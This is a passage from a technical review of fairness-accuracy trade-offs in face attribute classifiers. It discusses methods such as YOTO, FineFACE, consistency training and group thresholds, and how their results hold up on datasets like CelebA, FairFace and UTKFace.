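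In either case, these models used the same FairFace photographs, so the photographs must contain enough information to exceed the estimated limit. Chai and colleagues, who calculated a rival limit, also consider earlier attempts to quantify the best trade-offs improper, but they are criticizing the field in general.

### Estimating the limit from probabilities alone

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for estimating the best attainable trade-off without training a fair network. The method needs only each person's group and soft label, which is the probability $s$ that the person's label is positive.

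These probabilities are enough to estimate accuracy, because they give the chance that each prediction is wrong. Suppose five photographs in one group have $s$ values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the first three receive positive predictions and the expected number of errors is 1.1, so expected accuracy is 78%. Raising the threshold to 0.67 makes the third prediction negative, which lowers the positive rate from 60% to 40% and expected accuracy to 74%.

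The best thresholds under parity, derived earlier, depend on each group's share of the data and a constant $k$. Sharma and colleagues estimate the group shares from one part of the data, then use the rest to estimate accuracy and the parity gap at a given $k$. They find the $k$ that gives the required gap by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. They prove that, for any fixed $k$, the estimates approach the true values as the data grow, provided the soft labels are correct and vary continuously. A version for equal opportunity uses different thresholds.

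Sharma and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, on census records and on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that many people have labelled. Their curve had lower error at each level of unfairness than every competing method's except that of an algorithm called MIFPO, which gave a better curve for parity in almost all cases. They explain that MIFPO solves a substitute problem and does not guarantee that its curve is attainable, so a model's distance from that curve may overstate how much the model could improve.

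Sharma and colleagues did not test faces, and CelebA is poorly suited to their method because it has only one label per image. Researchers could ask many people to label each photograph and use the share of positive answers as $s$. They could also use a network's scores, as Sharma and colleagues did with a simple model on the census records, but the curve would depend on how well the network estimated the probabilities.

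### One network for the whole curve

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, ask the narrower question of how small the gap can be at a given accuracy for a particular type of network. The usual method would require training many networks, each with a different penalty weight $\lambda$.

They train one network that receives $\lambda$ as an extra input, using the YOTO approach ("You Only Train Once") that also appeared in Sakata and Fukuchi's comparison. Each training batch uses a new, randomly chosen $\lambda$ between 0.000001 and 10. Two small additional networks convert $\lambda$ into a multiplier $\sigma$ and a shift $\mu$, which adjust the main network's internal values $f$:

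$$f' = \sigma(\lambda)\,f + \mu(\lambda)$$

After training, the developer can vary $\lambda$ to obtain the whole curve. Training on CelebA took about 90 minutes, roughly as long as training one ordinary network. By contrast, Taufiq and colleagues trained about 40 networks for each comparison method.

*You Only Debias Once* (2025) also lets the developer set the trade-off after training. It tests the method on CelebA by predicting the "attractive" and smiling labels, with groups defined by sex and by age. As the fairness setting increases, the average scores of women and men both approach 0.5.

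### Confidence intervals for the curve

A finite test set can make one model look better than another by chance. To illustrate this, Taufiq and colleagues tested a single network on two random halves of the same data and got visibly different trade-off curves. They therefore compute confidence intervals for the curve, using images not used in training.

One of the methods they use is Hoeffding's inequality. With $n$ test images, a network's true accuracy is within

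$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of its measured accuracy with probability at least $1-\alpha$. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 1 point for 20,000 images and 2.7 points for 2,500. They calculate similar margins for the fairness gap.

Suppose a YOTO network has a measured accuracy of 90% and a parity gap of 10 points. After allowing for sampling error, the developer is 95% confident that its accuracy is at least 89% and its gap at most 12 points. The smallest attainable gap at 89% accuracy is then at most 12 points, because this network already achieves it. The developer can therefore identify a competing model with 89% accuracy and a 15-point gap as suboptimal. This reasoning holds even if the YOTO network is badly trained, but the interval would then be wide and the developer would detect fewer poor models.

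Finding a lower end for the interval is harder, because even if the network's gap is at least 8 points, a better network might reach 5. To account for this, Taufiq and colleagues train a few ordinary networks, usually two, at randomly chosen values of $\lambda$. If any of them beats the YOTO curve, they move the lower end down by the largest difference.

This adjustment misses any improvement that none of the extra networks achieves. They prove that the unknown difference shrinks as the training set grows, but only for a network that makes the gap on its training data as small as possible. In a simulation where they knew the true curve, their intervals contained it. Sakata and Fukuchi's results are less reassuring. YOTO had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods on both CelebA and UTKFace, though their tuning put it at a disadvantage.

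The upper end is therefore good evidence of what is attainable, but the lower end only weakly supports claims about what is impossible. Both ends apply only to the type of network tested, which for CelebA had two convolutional layers. The 95% guarantee covers each point on the curve separately, not the whole curve.

### Which methods fall short on smiling

Taufiq and colleagues predicted smiling on CelebA, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The smallest attainable parity gap rose sharply once accuracy exceeded 90%, whereas on their census and criminal-justice data it rose gradually with accuracy.

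They trained each competing method at many strengths and counted how many of the resulting models were detectably suboptimal:

| Method | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82% | 73% | 73% |
| Randomized thresholds on a trained network (RTO) | 44% | 55% | 29% |
| Penalty on the gap in average log scores | 0% | 27% | 27% |
| Penalty on the gap in average raw outputs | 12% | 3% | 3% |
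| Penalty on a smoothed estimate of the gap (KDE-fair) | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Penalty on the gap in average scores | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adversarial training did worst on all three criteria, consistent with its erratic results in Han and colleagues' benchmark. A developer who saw only its curve would overestimate how much accuracy must be given up for fairness. RTO also fell short on many models, even though its developers had proved that it is close to optimal. YOTO uses the same penalty as the method in the last row, which may be why none of the models in that row fell outside the range.

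These percentages treat each competing model's measured accuracy and gap as exact. Taufiq and colleagues repeated the count allowing for sampling error in those figures. Across all their datasets and criteria, the share of adversarial models that were detectably suboptimal fell from 45% to 20%, and the share for RTO fell from 35% to 23%.

In two cases on CelebA, some models had fairness gaps below the lower end of the interval. This happened for 15% of the models with a penalty on raw outputs under equal opportunity, and for 5% of the models with a penalty on log scores under demographic parity. Either the measured gaps were too small by chance, or the estimated minimum was too high.

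Limits that do not depend on the type of network can overstate what is attainable. Taufiq and colleagues used an existing method called FACT to calculate two such curves for the census data. One was too optimistic to be informative. None of the fairness methods they tested reached the other, even though FACT had derived it from a trained model.

### When most group labels are missing

Measuring a parity gap requires knowing each person's group, but some datasets, such as CelebA, lack race labels. A developer could predict the missing labels with another classifier, but its mistakes would distort the measured gap.

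Taufiq and colleagues use a small labelled sample to correct for the distortion that comes from using predicted groups. They calculate the gap on that sample with both the true and the predicted groups, and use the difference to estimate the distortion. They then measure the gap with predicted groups on a much larger unlabelled set and correct it by that estimate. Their interval allows for uncertainty in both steps.

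They tested this on CelebA by hiding the sex label for all but 50 of 2,550 images. When the classifier that predicted sex was less than 90% accurate, intervals based only on its predictions missed parts of the measured trade-off curves. The corrected intervals were wider but contained them.

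## Models that are both fairer and more accurate, and how they fare on other datasets

Most networks are less accurate than the photographs allow, so a better network can raise accuracy and narrow the gaps between groups at the same time. Several papers report both improvements. The value of such a result depends on the fairness measure, which is usually not demographic parity, and on whether the gains hold on photographs from another source.

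### FineFACE: adding fine detail

Zietlow and colleagues traced unequal error rates in large image networks to poor generalisation. In *FineFACE*, Manzoor and Rattani (2024) try to improve generalisation for every group by giving the classifier more detail. Their method needs no demographic labels in training.

An ordinary network classifies faces using its deepest layer, which responds to large structures such as the eyes and mouth. Earlier layers respond to edges, skin texture and the outline of the jaw, and the deepest layer may no longer contain this detail. FineFACE adds three classifiers, called experts, to a ResNet50. The experts use the features from the last three of the network's five stages. Each expert predicts the label and marks the region of the photograph that most influenced its prediction.

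Each round of training has five steps:

1. The deepest expert learns from the whole photograph. The program also crops and enlarges the regions that the experts marked.
2. The middle expert learns from the whole photograph or from one of the crops, chosen at random.
3. The shallowest expert does the same.
4. All three experts, and a fourth classifier that combines their features, learn from a crop based on all the marked regions together.
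5. The combined classifier learns from the whole photograph.

For a new face, FineFACE runs each of its four classifiers on the whole photograph and on the combined crop, then averages the eight scores.

### FineFACE on four datasets

Manzoor and Rattani trained FineFACE and an ordinary ResNet50 to predict sex on FairFace, then tested both on four datasets. One was LFWA+, a set of about 13,000 labelled faces. Their main fairness measure is the standard deviation of accuracy across groups, or "spread" for short. The groups are combinations of sex and race, except on CelebA, which has no race labels. Each cell gives the result for the ResNet50, then for FineFACE:

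| Test set | Overall accuracy | Spread | Accuracy for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 93.2% → 96.4% | 4.2 → 0.6 points | 82.4% → 95.1% |
| UTKFace | 81.9% → 88.5% | 11.1 → 5.0 points | 65.7% → 79.7% |
| LFWA+ | 95.3% → 98.6% | 7.7 → 1.9 points | 78.3% → 94.8% |
| CelebA | 93.2% → 98.0% | 2.2 → 1.3 points | 90.6% → 96.4% |

On all four datasets, FineFACE has higher overall accuracy than the ResNet50 and a smaller spread in accuracy across groups. On FairFace, however, it is less accurate than the ResNet50 for three of the 14 groups. The largest drop is for Middle Eastern men, from 97.8% to 96.1%.

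On new photographs, FineFACE maintains its lead over the ResNet50 better than it maintains similar accuracy across groups. The spread in its accuracy across groups is 0.6 points on FairFace but 5.0 on UTKFace, and its accuracy for Black women drops from 96.2% to 79.7%.

When the target is sex, a classifier's accuracy on men of a given race is its true positive rate for "male" in that race. Equal accuracy in all 14 groups would therefore satisfy equalized odds between races, but it would still leave a parity gap wherever the races had different shares of men.

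Manzoor and Rattani compare FineFACE with four other fairness methods for predicting sex, but only on FairFace and with groups defined by race alone. FineFACE was 96.5% accurate with a spread of 0.26 points. Among the other methods, the most accurate reached 94.7% with a spread of 1.72 points, and the one with the smallest spread, 1.59 points, reached 94.0%. FineFACE beat all four on both measures, although two of them were more accurate for Middle Eastern faces. The paper doesn't make this comparison on UTKFace or LFWA+, so it is unknown whether FineFACE also outperforms the other methods there.

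The underlying network may matter as much as the experts. An ordinary DenseNet, in which each layer passes its output to all later layers, was 94.8% accurate on FairFace with a spread of 0.9 points. Replacing the ResNet50 with a DenseNet thus achieves most of FineFACE's reduction in spread without any fairness method.

### FineFACE on 13 CelebA attributes

Manzoor and Rattani also trained FineFACE on the 13 CelebA attributes that Zietlow and colleagues used, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Its average accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 92.5% for an ordinary ResNet50. The equal opportunity gap was 1.2 points instead of 12.5, and the summed equalized odds gap was 1.4 points instead of 16.5. No other method in the comparison had higher overall accuracy or a smaller gap of either kind.

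The model doesn't dominate even the ResNet50 when accuracy is measured separately for each sex, because accuracy rose by 2.6 points for the worse-off sex but fell by 1.5 points for the better-off sex. For "Narrow eyes", accuracy for the worse-off sex also fell, from 92.0% to 88.0%.

The figures for the ResNet50 and several competing models match those that Zietlow and colleagues published in 2022, so Manzoor and Rattani seem to have reused them instead of training all the networks under the same conditions.

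FineFACE's results are also surprisingly even between the sexes. Averaged over 13 attributes, its accuracy is 92.94% for the better-off sex and 92.76% for the worse-off sex, so the 13 gaps add up to only 2.3 points. In a 2026 study of CelebA described below, accuracy on grey hair alone, which is one of the 13, is more than 3 points higher for women than for men with every method. Gaps as small as FineFACE's would need independent replication before anyone relied on them.

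### Reusing a face recognition network

Auditors who want to compare a system's results across groups often lack demographic labels, so they predict them with an existing model. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2025) shows how mistakes in those predictions distort the audit. Suppose a system works for 95% of one group and 85% of another of the same size. If the auditor's model puts 10% of each group in the other, the measured rates are 94% and 86%, and the gap appears to be 8 points instead of 10.

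To predict race and sex more reliably, one study trains a small non-linear classifier on the features of a network that has already learned to tell people apart, leaving the network itself unchanged. It trains the classifier on 100,000 images from BUPT, a dataset balanced by race, and tests it on different people from BUPT and on two other datasets, BFW and RFW.

The comparison is with the FairFace project's own model, which auditors use widely, and with the classifiers in DeepFace, a face analysis framework. Fairness is again the spread of accuracy across groups, which does not measure parity. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues themselves point out that random guessing would score almost perfectly on it. Each cell gives accuracy, then spread in points:

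| Target and test set | FairFace model | DeepFace | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, BFW | 87.9%, 3.5 | 82.3%, 1.7 | 95.0%, 1.2 |
| Race, RFW | 88.1%, 4.1 | 82.3%, 3.2 | 95.2%, 1.3 |
| Race, BUPT | 82.3%, 4.6 | 74.4%, 3.0 | 92.5%, 2.2 |
| Sex, BFW | 96.3%, 2.0 | 85.4%, 26.9 | 97.7%, 0.4 |
| Sex, BUPT | 98.1%, 1.3 | 91.2%, 25.6 | 98.6%, 1.9 |

The new model dominates both others on accuracy and spread in the first four rows. In the last row, it is more accurate than the FairFace model but has a larger spread. That row may favour the FairFace model because BUPT's sex labels came from that model's own predictions, by majority vote over each person's photographs. More than 99.5% of the labels were right in a check of 500 people, but even a few errors could matter because the two models' accuracies differ by only about half a point.

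The new model in the table has about twice as many parameters as the FairFace model. A smaller one, close to the FairFace model in size, shows the same pattern.

### Debiasing with other attributes

In *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also avoid demographic labels, but use the dataset's other labels. To debias a classifier that predicts "attractive", for example, they first train an ordinary network and look for the attribute, such as "big nose", across which its accuracy varies most. They can add a second attribute if a statistical test indicates that it is independent of the first.

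Combining the target with one such attribute gives four classes, and adding a second gives eight. A new loss pulls photographs of the same class together in the network's representation and pushes the classes apart. A second loss penalizes redundant features. If the chosen attribute is correlated with sex, separating the classes should also make the network's errors more equal between the sexes. Majumdar and colleagues then train an ordinary classifier on the learned features.

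They report the spread of accuracy and a measure of their own, Overall Performance Equality. For each group, the formula takes the difference between the actual and the correctly predicted positives, adds the same difference for negatives, adds the false positives and false negatives, and divides the total by twice the number of people. The first difference is the number of false negatives and the second is the number of false positives, so the formula counts each mistake twice and the result is the group's error rate. Overall Performance Equality is therefore the gap in accuracy between two groups, and the spread is exactly half of it.

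The next table lists accuracy, followed by the accuracy gap between the sexes in percentage points. The competing method, Learning from Failure, trains a second network with more weight on images that contradict the first network's biases. The new method uses one extra attribute in this comparison.

| Target | Ordinary network | Learning from Failure | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big nose, LFWA | 77.4%, 2.7 | 80.4%, 3.1 | 82.8%, 1.1 |
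| Black hair, LFWA | 87.6%, 5.4 | 90.4%, 4.3 | 91.0%, 3.4 |
| Five o'clock shadow, LFWA | 72.6%, 27.1 | 72.9%, 27.1 | 75.7%, 23.1 |
| Wearing necktie, CelebA | 93.0%, 18.0 | 93.0%, 18.0 | 96.3%, 9.2 |
| Sideburns, CelebA | 95.4%, 12.0 | 95.4%, 12.0 | 97.6%, 6.2 |
| Grey hair, CelebA | 96.8%, 5.9 | 96.8%, 5.9 | 98.0%, 3.4 |

The new method dominates the other two on these measures in every row, but the other two were weak on CelebA. There, the ordinary network and Learning from Failure have accuracies identical to a hundredth of a point for men, women, younger people and older people. Two networks trained differently would hardly agree so closely unless both predicted "no" for every image. The ordinary network certainly did so for bangs on LFWA, where Majumdar and colleagues list every kind of prediction.

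Those counts also show how far equal accuracy can be from demographic parity:

| Bangs, LFWA | Ordinary network (always "no") | New method, two extra attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, men | 85.9% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy, women | 75.1% | 91.6% |
| Gap in accuracy | 10.7 points | 0.1 points |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 points | 12.9 points |
| Demographic parity gap | 0 points | 9.9 points |

The new method is almost equally accurate for both sexes, but it predicts bangs for 23% of women and 13% of men. Since 25% of the women and 14% of the men actually have bangs, any reasonably accurate classifier would have a parity gap of about this size.

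Majumdar and colleagues use this example to argue that older measures fail because they are zero for a useless network. The gap in accuracy has the same weakness when base rates are equal, because always answering "no" would then be equally accurate for both groups.

They also took networks trained on LFWA and tested them on CelebA. Averaged over all the targets, the gap in accuracy between the sexes was 15.4 points with the new method and 18.0 with ordinary training. On LFWA itself, the new method's average gap was 7.4 points. The paper doesn't report the networks' accuracy on CelebA, so it doesn't show whether the new method is still both fairer and more accurate there.

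### Dominance that reverses on new photographs

Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues provide a clear example of a reversal, in an experiment they regard as a failure. They could not reproduce the FairFace model, whose training code is not public. One of their attempts trained the same type of network from scratch on the 100,000 BUPT images:

| Predicting race | Original FairFace model | Same type of network, trained on BUPT |
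|---|---|---|
| BUPT | 82.3%, spread 4.6 | 89.4%, spread 2.3 |
| BFW | 87.9%, spread 3.5 | 78.2%, spread 5.0 |
| RFW | 88.1%, spread 4.1 | 77.8%, spread 6.9 |

The retrained network is better than the original on both accuracy and spread when tested on BUPT, but worse on both when tested on the other two datasets. Balanced training data did not prevent this. When the researchers instead kept a pre-trained face recognition network of the same type fixed and trained only a small classifier on the same BUPT images, accuracy was about 92% on both BFW and RFW. Pre-training on a million other photographs probably explains the better result.

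An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, tested whether a fairness method's advantage survives such a move. They trained networks to predict sex on UTKFace and tested them on FairFace, comparing two race groups. Their equalized odds gap is the average of the two gaps in error rates, and the figures are averages over five runs:

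| Training | Accuracy, UTKFace | Equalized odds gap, UTKFace | Accuracy, FairFace | Equalized odds gap, FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 4.8 points | 74.5% | 9.9 points |
| LAFTR | 93.2% | 2.4 points | 74.4% | 9.8 points |
| LAFTR, matching the two datasets' features | 91.3% | 2.7 points | 74.3% | 8.3 points |
| LAFTR, ordinary consistency training | 96.6% | 2.2 points | 83.9% | 9.3 points |
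| LAFTR, balanced consistency training | 96.1% | 2.6 points | 85.5% | 5.7 points |

On UTKFace, a network trained with LAFTR, the adversarial method meant to remove group information from the representation, is both fairer and more accurate than one trained ordinarily. This advantage disappears on FairFace, where both networks lose about 19 points of accuracy and each have a fairness gap of nearly 10 points.

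In a second experiment with fewer UTKFace images, LAFTR was again more accurate and fairer than ordinary training on UTKFace, with a gap of 3.6 points compared with 4.7. On FairFace, the order reversed, and LAFTR was slightly less accurate, with a gap of 7.8 points compared with 6.1. The gaps varied between runs by 1 to 2 points, so the reversal could partly be chance.

### What consistency training recovers

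Consistency training uses photographs from the new source without their target labels. The network predicts a label for each photograph and keeps only confident predictions. It then learns to predict the same label for rotated, shifted or brightened copies of the photograph. An and colleagues exclude colour changes, which might alter a person's apparent race.

In the ordinary version, groups with many confident predictions dominate the training. An and colleagues group the photographs by race and predicted sex and give more weight to groups with few confident predictions, so they need to know the race of each person in the new photographs.

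Compared with LAFTR alone, balanced consistency training recovered about 11 of the 19 points of accuracy lost in the move and removed about 4 of the 7 points the move had added to the equalized odds gap. Ordinary consistency training recovered most of the accuracy but left the gap almost unchanged.

The comparison somewhat favours consistency training, because An and colleagues chose the best version of the consistency-trained networks using labelled FairFace images, but chose the ordinary and LAFTR networks using UTKFace images. In the second experiment, balanced consistency training again raised accuracy on FairFace, to 84.7%, but its equalized odds gap was 7.0 points, no better than the 6.1 points from ordinary training. It did make accuracy more even across the four combinations of sex and race.

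### Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

In *Face4FairShifts*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) built a dataset with larger differences between sources. It contains 100,000 faces in four domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The 30,000 photographs come from CelebA, and the other images from existing collections and web searches. At least three annotators labelled each image.

The first test splits all the images at random into training and test sets, regardless of domain. The models predict whether a person is elderly. With sex as the sensitive attribute, five fairness methods had accuracies from 74.5% to 79.3% and parity gaps from 7.1 to 9.2 points. FNF, which transforms the groups' data to make the groups hard to tell apart, was the most accurate and had a summed equalized odds gap of 7.0 points.

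The second test trains models on three domains and tests them on the fourth, and the results are averages over the four possible choices of test domain. Six other methods had accuracies from 74.6% to 82.3%, parity gaps from 12.5 to about 15 points, and equalized odds gaps from 13.2 to 15.4 points. The parity gaps are clearly larger than in the first test, but because the two tests share no methods, Lin and colleagues' results cannot show how much of the difference is due to the new domain, or whether a new domain changes the ranking of methods.

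The ranking does change from one dataset to another. Lin and colleagues ran the second test on two further datasets. On FairFace they held out one race group at a time, and on a combination of UTKFace and FairFace they held out one of the two sources. FCR is An and colleagues' balanced consistency training. Each cell gives accuracy, then the parity gap between the sexes in points:

| Method | FairFace | UTKFace and FairFace | Face4FairShifts |
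|---|---|---|---|
| FCR | 87.4%, 10.2 | 84.2%, 8.2 | 78.9%, 14.2 |
| EIIL | 82.1%, 15.1 | 80.3%, 12.0 | 76.1%, 14.9 |
| FVAE | 86.3%, about 13 | 83.2%, about 12 | 74.6%, about 15 |
| FATDM | 91.3%, 11.2 | 89.1%, 8.3 | 81.4%, 13.3 |
| FLAIR | 91.7%, 10.1 | 88.3%, 9.2 | 82.3%, 13.0 |
| FEDORA | 92.4%, 10.5 | 90.1%, 9.0 | 82.2%, 12.5 |

FCR has the smallest parity gap of the six methods on UTKFace and FairFace, the two datasets An and colleagues used to test it. On Face4FairShifts, three methods dominate it on accuracy and parity. FLAIR is Pareto-optimal on FairFace and Face4FairShifts, but FATDM and FEDORA dominate it on UTKFace. Only FEDORA is Pareto-optimal on all three datasets, though it does not dominate all five other methods on any of them.

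The ranking of the five methods in the first test also changes with the dataset. FNF dominates the other four on accuracy and the parity gap between the sexes on CelebA, UTKFace and Face4FairShifts. On the combination of UTKFace and FairFace, CSAD is more accurate than FNF and has the same gap. Lin and colleagues retrained each method on each dataset, so a method can lose its lead even when it is trained on the new photographs.

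All these accuracies on Face4FairShifts may be lower than what you would get by giving every face the same answer. In a separate test of predicting age on held-out domains, one method was 88.2% accurate but had an F1 score of only 3.75%, which happens when a classifier gives nearly everyone the more common answer. If the age labels were the same in both tests, as the paper's description suggests, always answering "not elderly" would be about 88% accurate with a parity gap of zero, making it more accurate than all six methods in the table's last column and at least as fair by that measure.

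### BalancedFace: more even results at slightly lower accuracy

In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) changed the training data instead of the method. They combined images from FairFace, UTKFace and other collections into BalancedFace, which they designed to have equal numbers of images for 189 combinations of age, race and sex. They then trained the same small network on each of three datasets to predict sex.

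The middle columns show the share of women and men whose sex the network predicted correctly, from the lowest to the highest of five race groups. The last column measures parity by taking the ratio of each group's rate of positive predictions to White people's rate and averaging how far these ratios are from 1.

| Dataset | Women, by race | Men, by race | Average distance from parity |
|---|---|---|---|
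| UTKFace | 55.0–88.2% | 65.0–92.5% | 0.09 |
| FairFace | 65.0–84.5% | 68.2–76.1% | 0.06 |
| BalancedFace | 72.1–81.0% | 71.5–78.0% | 0.02 |

BalancedFace gave the most even results on both measures, with slightly lower overall accuracy than the other two datasets. The results were more even partly because some of the higher rates fell. Compared with FairFace, the rate for Black women rose from 65.0% to 72.1%, but the rate for East Asian women fell from 84.5% to 81.0%.

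Bahiru and colleagues tested each network on held-out images from its own dataset. BalancedFace includes infants and people over 70, whose sex may be harder to predict, so the network trained on it may have been less accurate because its test was harder. Its more even results could also come from the make-up of the test images. Testing all three networks on the same photographs would show whether these differences come from the networks or the test images.

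The choice of network also matters a lot. Bahiru and colleagues trained only the last layers of a network designed for general images, and on FairFace it recognised between 65% and 85% of people in each group. FineFACE was at least 95% accurate for every group on that dataset.

### Why an advantage can disappear

A change in base rates, the share of positive labels in each group, can be enough to break demographic parity. An and colleagues prove that a classifier that satisfies equalized odds continues to do so if only the group sizes or base rates change and the distribution of photographs within each combination of group and label stays the same. But the demographic parity gap of such a classifier grows with the difference in base rates between groups.

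The photographs usually differ between datasets too. Suppose a classifier has no gap in true positive rates between groups on sharp photographs and a gap of 10 points on blurred ones. Its overall gap is 1 point on a dataset where a tenth of each group's photographs are blurred, and 9 points where nine-tenths are. An and colleagues recommend training for equal error rates under every such condition, but a developer cannot do this for conditions missing from the training data, such as a cartoon style.

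Datasets can also define the same label differently. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, "elderly" means 60 or older on Face4FairShifts but 50 or older on UTKFace and FairFace. A network trained on one definition will misclassify many people in their fifties under the other. If one group has more people of that age, its accuracy will fall further. The relation between accuracy and fairness can change between datasets too. In Dehdashtian and colleagues' study, the most accurate pre-trained models tended to be the fairest on FairFace but had large error-rate gaps on CelebA.

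Some advantages may never have been real, because fairness gaps measured on small groups are noisy. One of An and colleagues' UTKFace test sets has 565 White men and 285 non-White men. If a network were truly 90% accurate for both, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{565} + \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{285}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1.7 points, since a gap counts as positive in whichever direction it falls. LAFTR's lead over ordinary training in that experiment was only 1 point. Both networks classified the same images, which removes some of the noise from the comparison, but fairness scores also vary between training runs more than accuracy does.

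The spread of accuracy across groups has the same problem. If seven race groups had 1,500 test faces each and a network were truly 96.5% accurate on every group, chance alone would typically produce a measured spread of about 0.4 points. FineFACE's spread of 0.26 across races is therefore about as low as can be measured with a test of that size, and a rival with a measured spread of 0.4 might be just as even across races.

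### Thresholds that stop equalizing the rates

Suppose a smile classifier's scores are correct probabilities and a dataset has equal numbers of women and men. Women's scores are spread evenly from 0.35 to 0.85 and men's from 0.15 to 0.65, so 60% of women and 40% of men are smiling. With a single threshold of 0.5, the classifier predicts smiling for 70% of women and 30% of men. With thresholds of 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men, it predicts smiling for 50% of each.

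The developer now uses both rules on two new datasets, where women's scores are the same as before. In the first, men smile less often, and their scores are all 0.1 lower. In the second, a set of posed portraits, men smile as often as women, and the men's scores are all 0.2 higher.

| Dataset | Single threshold: accuracy, parity gap | Group thresholds: accuracy, parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5%, 40 points | 62.5%, 0 points |
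| Men's scores 0.1 lower | 67.5%, 60 points | 65.5%, 20 points |
| Men's scores 0.2 higher | 64.5%, 0 points | 62.5%, 40 points |

On the posed portraits, the group thresholds produce positive predictions for 90% of men and 50% of women. The single threshold is more accurate on these portraits and has a smaller parity gap, although the group thresholds were the most accurate way to reach parity on the original data.

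Better lighting could raise men's scores by the same 0.2 even if no more of them were smiling. The parity gaps would be the same as in the last row, but accuracy would fall to 60.5% with the single threshold and 54.5% with the group thresholds. The same risk probably applies to networks trained with a parity penalty, because Lohaus and colleagues found that such networks can behave much like group thresholds.

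The developer can restore demographic parity by choosing new thresholds on photographs from the new source. This requires the scores and each person's sex, but not labels for who is smiling, because demographic parity does not depend on the true labels. Resetting thresholds for equalized odds would also require those labels.
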